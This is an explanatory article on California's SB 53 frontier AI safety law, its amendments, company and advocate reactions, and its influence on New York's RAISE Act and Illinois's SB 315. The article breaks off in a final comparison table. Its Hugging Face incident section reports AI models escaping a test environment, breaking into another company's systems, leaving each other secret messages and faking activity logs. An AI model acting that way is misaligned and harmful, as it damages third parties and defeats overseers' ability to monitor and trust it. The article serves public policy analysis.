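# Reception of Gavin Newsom's SB 53 and its influence on other AI laws

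## What does SB 53 require, and what did Newsom claim for it?

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (often called the TFAIA in legal writing), is a California law on the safety of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of these models must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and must report serious incidents to the state. They may not punish safety staff who raise concerns. The law does not require models to be licensed or to meet a technical standard before release.

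### From the veto to the signature

The law's author, San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, had tried to pass a much stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a large model and to keep the ability to shut it down. It would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required third-party audits and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat offenses.

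Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. In the veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reprinted at length, Newsom objected that SB 1047 looked only at the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might turn out just as dangerous. It also took no account of whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. But Newsom did not dispute the danger. The message accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone, "especially absent federal action by Congress". (Two years later, as LAist reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Newsom revived parts of the vetoed bill by executive order.)

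After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, summed up its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies should disclose how they manage risk and outsiders should have ways to check. The group recommended incident reporting, wider protection for whistleblowers and independent third-party evaluation. It argued that transparency alone would fall short because developers can disclose only what they know. It also warned against using company size to decide who is covered, since small firms can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The final law departs from the group's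 advice on both third-party evaluation and company size.

The group did not endorse any bill, but Wiener took up its recommendations three weeks later, on 9 July 2025, in a press release titled *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Until then, SB 53 had dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The July amendments added the disclosure duties that now make up most of the law. The Assembly passed the final version 57–7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it 29–8 the next day.

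### The duties

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

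Most of the duties turn on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind. The model has to do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
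- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, and how the company reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, security for unreleased model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves), responses to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight. Finally, it must explain how the company draws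 on national and international standards and when it updates the framework.

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its September *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards. As written, a company could set lax thresholds and comply by keeping to them. The company is legally required to follow the framework it publishes. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

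Every frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only include their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card, the technical document that many companies already release with a model, meets the requirement if it contains this information. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must give the reason and keep the unredacted version for five years.

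**Internal use.** Large frontier developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

**Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal or other reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without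 the disclosure. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply only to large frontier developers that fail to publish required documents, make required reports, tell the truth or follow their frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but this section sets no fine for failing to do so. San Francisco Public Press calculated that the maximum fine would be $20,000 per life in an event with 50 victims, but the fine is for the violation, not the deaths. SB 53 creates no liability for the harm itself and does not change other laws on that subject.

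### What counts as a critical safety incident

Four kinds of event trigger a report. The last column gives the wording of the draft of 8 July 2025.

| Event | Death or injury required? | Excludes evaluations? | July draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Yes | No | Required no harm |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | No: more than $1 billion in property damage is enough | No | Same event, but with a threshold of 100 people |
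| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes | No | Also counted damage to money or property |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes, if the evaluation is designed to elicit this behavior | Did not require increased catastrophic risk |

Only the deception category lets the state learn of a problem before it causes serious harm. It excludes deception during tests built to provoke it, but still covers a model that deceives its developer during any other test. The larger gap is that none of the four categories covers a model that breaks into another company's servers and does a few million dollars of damage, but injures nobody and never deceives its developer. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that real incidents in the summer of 2026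 fell into this gap.

The whistleblower chapter contains a different version of the definition. That version counts theft of model weights if it causes property damage, and it is not limited to frontier models. It affects which employees are protected but does not expand what a company must report.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is only required to review those from developers. Starting in 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymized summary every year.

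### What changed between July and September 2025

The bill was strongest after 16 July, when Wiener accepted committee amendments. Further amendments on 29 August and 5 September cut it back. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen cuts and said they were all made "to address opposition concerns".

It is harder to establish who asked for which changes. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with the trade group TechNet. Wiener could not recall many of the details, and staff declined to say who was responsible for individual edits. San Francisco Public Press requested the legislative records but received only letters to committees,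 which are the best available evidence for most of the changes.

The July amendments to SB 53 would have required large developers to get an independent audit every year, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its framework and flagged any passages too vague to check. The final text doesn't require audits, and no public record shows who wanted them removed. Newsom later signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for outside assessments, as Senator Jerry McNerney announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

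The draft of 8 July had no revenue threshold. The committee added one of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had used in its own transparency proposal, and the final text raised it to $500 million. The trade groups' letters do not account for the increase, because the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed any test based on company size and wanted one based on a model's risk. The committee's July version exempted companies below the threshold altogether, but the final law requires those that train a frontier model to publish a short transparency report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

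Amendments on 5 September narrowed the bill's definition of an incident. Theft of model weights would count only if it led to death or injury. The amendments also removed a fifth category, which would have required a company to report the first time a model crossed one of its own danger thresholds. The Chamber's coalition had complained of "vague triggers" and of having to report incidents at other firms that build on a developer's model. San Francisco Public Press also reported that the victim threshold fell from 100 to 50 in September, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed that change among the July amendments.

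In July the bill's whistleblower protections covered employees generally, along with contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who work on catastrophic risk, board members and corporate officers. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders exposing proprietary information. The Chamber's coalition had objected to calling contractors "employees" but suggested a separate term that would still have included them, so the final text narrowed the protections more than the coalition had asked. Under the statute, a covered employee can report a violation of the act before any harm occurs, contrary to the same news report, which said that outside the catastrophic scenario the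 protection applies only once someone has been hurt. Staff outside the covered group keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

The definition of catastrophic risk has the clearest documentary record. In July the coalition asked for it to exclude federal operations, publicly available data and cases where a model made no material contribution. The final text excludes all three in some form, but it still includes cyber threats and theft by deception, which the coalition also wanted left out.

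The final law lowered the overall maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million but raised the maximum for minor violations. The July version of the bill applied the $10 million maximum only to repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. It capped the fine for an unknowing and harmless violation at $10,000 and allowed 30 days to fix a first one. The final law has a single maximum of $1 million and no grace period.

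### The claim at the signing

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), a press release from the Governor of California's office, says that SB 53 "presents a model for the nation to follow". The office makes this claim in the unsigned body of the release, directly after a sentence on the federal government's failure to enact comprehensive AI policy. In his own quotation in the release, Newsom instead calls California a national leader and the law "first-in-the-nation".

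Newsom did make a similar claim in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, the letter to the state Senate that accompanied the signature. Newsom (2025) wrote that California's standing in technology gave it an opportunity to provide "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", especially while the country had no comprehensive federal framework and no national AI safety standards. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted the same passage in its report on the signing. So it is fair to attribute the idea, though not the slogan, to Newsom. The letter is a little more modest than the press release, since it describes an opportunity to provide a model, while the press release presents the model as already in place.

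Newsom also described the law as a way of "pressing the federal government to act on national standards". If Washington adopted standards at least as protective, Newsom wrote, California should align with them so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting rules. In the letter, he pointed to a mechanism for this in SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are equivalent or stricter, and a developer that follows it then counts as complying with California's incident-reporting rules. The mechanism covers only incident reports. The Legislature would have to pass another law to align the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblowers with federal standards, unless Congress preempted them.

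## How did companies, industry groups and safety advocates judge the law?

Before SB 53 passed, safety groups and unions supported it, trade groups opposed it or demanded changes, and the AI companies were split. In summer 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' systems, but the break-ins did not trigger the law's reporting requirement. OpenAI then asked for a stronger law, and Newsom began work on one.

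### The AI companies in 2025

OpenAI wanted a much broader version of the federal compliance option that ended up in SB 53. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while the bill was in the Assembly. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's AI Code of Practice, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code, and it had agreed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing its models for national security risks. Under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI could therefore have satisfied California with commitments it was already making.

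Lehane argued that federal bodies can run tests that "a state simply cannot do", because the tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. That is a good reason not to have California test models, which SB 53 never required. OpenAI's public post about the letter (2025) put more weight on the danger of a patchwork of state laws, pointing to some 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. OpenAI also wanted California to create a "national model", the same idea Newsom's office used to describe SB 53 seven weeks later. But OpenAI wanted the state to defer to federal and global rules, whereas signing the EU code does not exempt a company from any of SB 53's requirements.

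Neither the letter nor the post mentions SB 53 by name, and reporters later disagreed about whether OpenAI had opposed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dated the opposition to 2024, when the bill was SB 1047. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* called SB 53 a law that OpenAI "once opposed", but further down reported only that the company did not support it until after Newsom signed it.

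Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears among the registered supporters or opponents that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed on 11 September 2025. Either company could still have applied pressure indirectly, since trade groups lobby for their members under their own names. KQED linked to a Politico Pro story whose web address mentions "apparent input from OpenAI, others" in the September amendments. This suggests that OpenAI tried to shape the bill, but none of these records show the company asking lawmakers to reject it. After the signing, a Meta spokesperson called the law a positive step toward balanced regulation.

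Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after amendments narrowed it, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It noted that the leading companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but argued that competition might tempt them to cut back and that a legal duty would remove that temptation.

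Anthropic had endorsed a bill that required little new work from it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company already did the testing and disclosure in the bill. He had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, whose precise tests seemed likely to go out of date. But Anthropic also wanted SB 53 to go further. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, asked for more detail about tests and safeguards, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Under the law, the California Department of Technology only recommends new definitions each year, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them.

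### The trade groups' objections

The committee's list of opponents includes Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, and the Consumer Technology Association. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said they would oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the 5 September amendments.

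The most common objection was that state laws would multiply and conflict. SB 53 reduces this problem inside California by barring cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models, but it can't stop other states from writing different ones. New York's Legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, which gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gave them 15 days. Supporters such as Anthropic accepted this drawback because Congress had not acted.

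Companies and industry groups disagreed about how the rules should treat startups. OpenAI wanted smaller developers exempted from state rules, while CCIA and its allies opposed any test based on company size. Under SB 53, a startup that never trains a frontier model has no duties, and one that does has only the lighter duties. CCIA and its allies therefore exaggerated when they wrote that the bill covered frontier models only if their developers had $500 million in revenue.

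Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, objected that the law regulates how companies develop AI instead of how people misuse it. SB 53 does impose duties before a model's release, but it doesn't set technical standards. The committee answered that the most serious risks may emerge "well before deployment", when only the developer is using the model, and events in 2026 supported this view.

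The coalition also had narrower complaints, and the law meets some of them:

| Complaint | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| Disclosures could expose trade secrets or help attackers | Companies may redact what they publish. Summaries about internal use stay confidential, and only state staff with a specific need may see them. |
| Companies may not know all the facts within 15 days | A company can amend its report later. |
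| A paperwork error could cost $1 million | The fine depends on severity, but there is no grace period for fixing mistakes. |
| Developers could have to answer for changes that others make to their models | Harm does not count toward catastrophic risk if the model did not materially contribute to it. There is no general exemption for modified models. |
| California already protects whistleblowers | SB 53 also protects reports of catastrophic dangers that break no law. |

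### Support and criticism from safety advocates

Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Other supporters included the University of California, the state's labor federation, Common Sense Media and several AI safety organizations. Encode and its allies still supported the bill as a first step after it lost its audit requirement.

The fullest defense of this approach came a year later in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One of Ziosi's twelve co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led the working group behind SB 53. The paper's summary, republished by the research group GovAI, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but serious harm may occur before they act if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing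 evidence. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, and public bodies check the claims.

Critics doubted that the final law left the state much ability to check on companies. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the tech industry. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell argued that late amendments had left too few people protected. The committee, whose members had backed the bill, conceded that it gave no whistleblower protection to outside auditors or red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The committee also called the penalties "much more lenient" than those in SB 1047.

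The two sides agreed that California needed better evidence about AI risks, but disagreed about whether companies would supply it when nobody audits them and they don't have to report most incidents until someone is hurt.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

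This is easy to follow for most of the definition, because nobody died or was injured and nothing suggests damage of over $1 billion. The deception category is harder, because it requires no injury. The nonprofit METR, which investigated the incident, found that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The models were taking a cybersecurity test, which is not obviously an evaluation "designed to elicit" deception. The state could still conclude that the behavior did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, but that is a judgment call, which a company has to make before the state hears about the incident.

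The public learned the details because OpenAI released them and let outside investigators in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the investigators had done a good job but had not really addressed OpenAI's "organizational failures". A mandatory audit might not have uncovered more, but OpenAI would have had less freedom to limit its scope.

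Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". There is some support for this in the committee's summary of SB 1047, which lists penalties for models that cause theft or property damage as well as injury. The models had broken in to steal the answers to their test. But whether a court would have applied those penalties is unknown, and punishing a hack is different from preventing it. Calvin made a more cautious argument: had Newsom signed SB 1047, California could already have been setting up mandatory audits. (Wiener was running for Congress at the time, with substantial support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees.)

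Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The public can read the companies' frameworks but has no easy way to tell whether the companies follow them.

Newsom's office rejected the criticism of the SB 1047 veto. Spokesperson Tara Gallegos replied that the governor had since signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Office of Emergency Services said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a correct description of the text, but in the Hugging Face incident an AI company's own models did the hacking, and loss of control is one of the dangers SB 53 names.

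### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI lab to ask California to amend SB 53, according to The Next Web. In a LinkedIn post that Engadget quoted, the company proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections to stop models from defeating a developer's own security controls.

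The first proposal describes the Hugging Face hack closely. But a duty to monitor for such conduct would not by itself require reporting it, so the state might still not hear of the next case unless lawmakers also changed the reporting rules.

Calvin welcomed OpenAI's acknowledgment that a model can be dangerous before release, but called its account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now runs an AI verification institute, wrote in the *Guardian* that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposals could create a regulatory "moat", because OpenAI could afford the extra monitoring more easily than a newcomer, but that the protections might still be necessary.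 OpenAI had made the same argument about compliance costs in 2025.

OpenAI also backed four other California bills. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reported that the bills included a framework for independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

### California's follow-up

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on those subjects, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state certifies independent verification organizations to do the assessments. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that companies have an incentive to take part because, if someone later sues them over harm from their AI, an audit is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence. Neither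 law requires AI developers to undergo an audit.

Newsom went further on 18 September with an executive order. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sped up work on both laws, with a deadline of 1 May 2027 for SB 813's certification criteria. It also told the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. The agency had to consider at least four:

- placing independent verifiers inside the labs of large frontier developers;
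- having outsiders verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss-of-control events like the recent ones.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, called this a "change of tune" because SB 1047 had included a kill switch and outside audits. The order asked whether such amendments to SB 53 would be feasible and effective, but did not make them.

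The state published the recommendations on 18 November, two days late. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich had advised the agency as outside experts. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself, whereas SB 53 lets each company write its own. The state would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

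Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) says that companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours to report critical ones instead of 15 days. Whistleblower protections would extend to former employees and to contractors, whom lawmakers removed from SB 53 in 2025. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies so that they would not depend on those companies for work. Rif Saurous of METR had told a Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

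Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same week over cyberattacks by its agents, so OpenAI may face legal consequences even though SB 53 did not require it to report the hack.

None of the recommendations is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency clause would make it take effect sooner, but requires a two-thirds vote.

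## How did SB 53 change New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law?

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul later agreed to sign the bill only if lawmakers replaced most of its text with text from SB 53. Illinois then combined the two states' laws in SB 315 and added a yearly outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires.

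### The bill New York passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored RAISE. The first draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (March 2025), required annual independent audits and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. The text the Senate passed on 12 June contained neither provision, according to PolicyRisk's legislative tracker, *New York S 6953*. A guide from the law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lists both among the provisions removed in the later rewrite, but they were already gone when lawmakers voted.

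The bill was still much stricter than SB 53. As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Newsom's vetoed SB 1047 would have. Developers had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could ask to see a company's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could also seek a court order.

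### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors often settle disputes over a bill through chapter amendments, which are changes the legislature agrees to pass after the governor signs. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe this as essentially a way to sign bills instead of vetoing them. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Hochul opened the talks on the RAISE Act with a text "nearly verbatim" to SB 53. Hochul treated it as a best offer, but the legislators could not accept it, and the talks seemed to have stalled. The sponsors eventually accepted California's text as the base and won several changes to it.

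Hochul signed the original bill on those terms on 19 December 2025. The Senate passed the agreed amendments 58–1 on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly followed on 11 March, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Hochul signed them on 27 March. The result, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches SB 53 on each of these points:

| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended, following SB 53 |
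|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
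| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Illegal | No ban |
| Incidents to report | Critical harm, and certain events that show an increased risk of it | SB 53's four categories, three of which require actual harm |
| Transparency report for each new model | No | Yes |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

The rewrite added some duties. The sponsors had wanted to keep the test based on computing costs because, as City & State explained, some advanced developers raise billions from investors but earn little revenue. The old test would also have covered more foreign companies, including Chinese ones. Under the amended law, a low-revenue company that trains a frontier model faces only the lighter duties, as in California.

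The new definition of an incident mattered within months. The June text required developers to report a critical failure of their controls, or autonomous behavior that no user had requested, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The Hugging Face hack fits that description far better than it fits SB 53's categories. The June text was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so if Hochul had signed it without the deal, it would have been in force from March 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the hack in July.

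OpenAI could still have argued that the hack did not make mass harm more likely, or that RAISE did not apply because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. But New York replaced a definition that might have covered the hack with one that, according to California's own emergency office, did not cover it.

### What New York kept and added

The RAISE Act's sponsors kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. They also kept the rule that the 72 hours start once a developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait to finish its investigation before reporting. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each, three times California's maximum.

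New York also changed the rules for safety frameworks. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each risk, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This should make it harder to comply with a page of general principles, although both states let the company choose its own danger thresholds.

New York's larger addition is a regulator, an office for frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the cybersecurity of financial companies. Large frontier developers must file a statement with the office listing their main owners and contacts, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. Unlike California's emergency office, New York's can also write rules to carry out the act and consider new reporting or publication duties,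 such as requiring more information after an incident.

New York left SB 53's whistleblower protections out of the RAISE Act, even though Hochul's opening offer was nearly a copy of SB 53. An employee in New York who reports a catastrophic risk must rely on the state's general employment laws.

Hochul said the RAISE Act "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and creates "a unified benchmark" among leading tech states, as quoted in eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Gounardes told City & State that it was "the strongest law in the country". Bores said it had proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry were trying to claim it was.

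New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' press release, lists the shorter deadline, the new office and the higher fines as gains over California's law. The comparison is accurate, but it doesn't mention that New York's law has no whistleblower section. The law was also much weaker than the bill the sponsors had passed six months earlier, and City & State called it "watered down" in its headline.

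New York spent the autumn of 2026 preparing for the law to take effect on 1 January 2027. The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), got its first full-time employee in September. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul also raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch". The act's rulemaking clause deals mainly with reporting and publication, so requiring a kill switch would probably take new legislation.

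DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois moved faster. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records that a floor amendment replaced the entire text of an existing bill, SB 315, with the AI legislation. The Senate passed it on 21 May 2026, the General Assembly finished passing it on 29 May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Daily Herald described the law as modeled on those of California and New York, and quoted Pritzker saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation".

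Much of Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats SB 53 almost word for word, including the definitions, the topics a safety framework must cover and the whistleblower section. Illinois used California's word "approaches" in the framework requirements instead of New York's "handles". It adopted New York's 72-hour deadline, higher fine for repeat violations, and ownership statements and fees, although Illinois requires companies to renew their statements every year.

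The statement by the bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, on the website of the Illinois Senate Democrats calls the law "the first of its kind in the country". That is true only of its audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. (A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days.) The process works like this:

1. The developer chooses an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
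2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may insist that the auditor read it on site, and may restrict note-taking and copying.
3. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

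Several of these provisions, including the 90-day rule and the assessment of whether senior staff have enough authority, closely resemble the audit section of New York's March 2025 draft. That draft would have let the attorney general read the unredacted report, whereas Illinois gives its officials access on request only "with redactions".

The audit should help address California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's complaint that nobody could tell whether companies were following SB 53. But it tests compliance rather than safety, so a company with a lax framework could pass by following it. The audit also covers only the act's section on frameworks and disclosures, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident. The company picks and pays its own auditor, an arrangement that California's advisers proposed to change in November 2026.

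Illinois also lets companies comply through federal rules. In California and New York, a federal standard that the state has recognized can replace only the duty to report incidents. In Illinois, a recognized standard can replace any part of the act that it matches, but the state may recognize a standard only if that standard also requires equivalent or stricter audits.

SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous reporting channel for whistleblowers, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's guide, incorrectly says that Illinois went beyond California by requiring these. California's whistleblower section is stronger in some ways, because it lets employees who win in court recover their legal fees and makes it easier to get an order that stops retaliation while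 a case is pending. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the new act in good faith.

### The three laws compared

The three states define a frontier model, a large frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in almost the same words. They differ mainly in how they enforce the duties:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
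|---|---|---|---|
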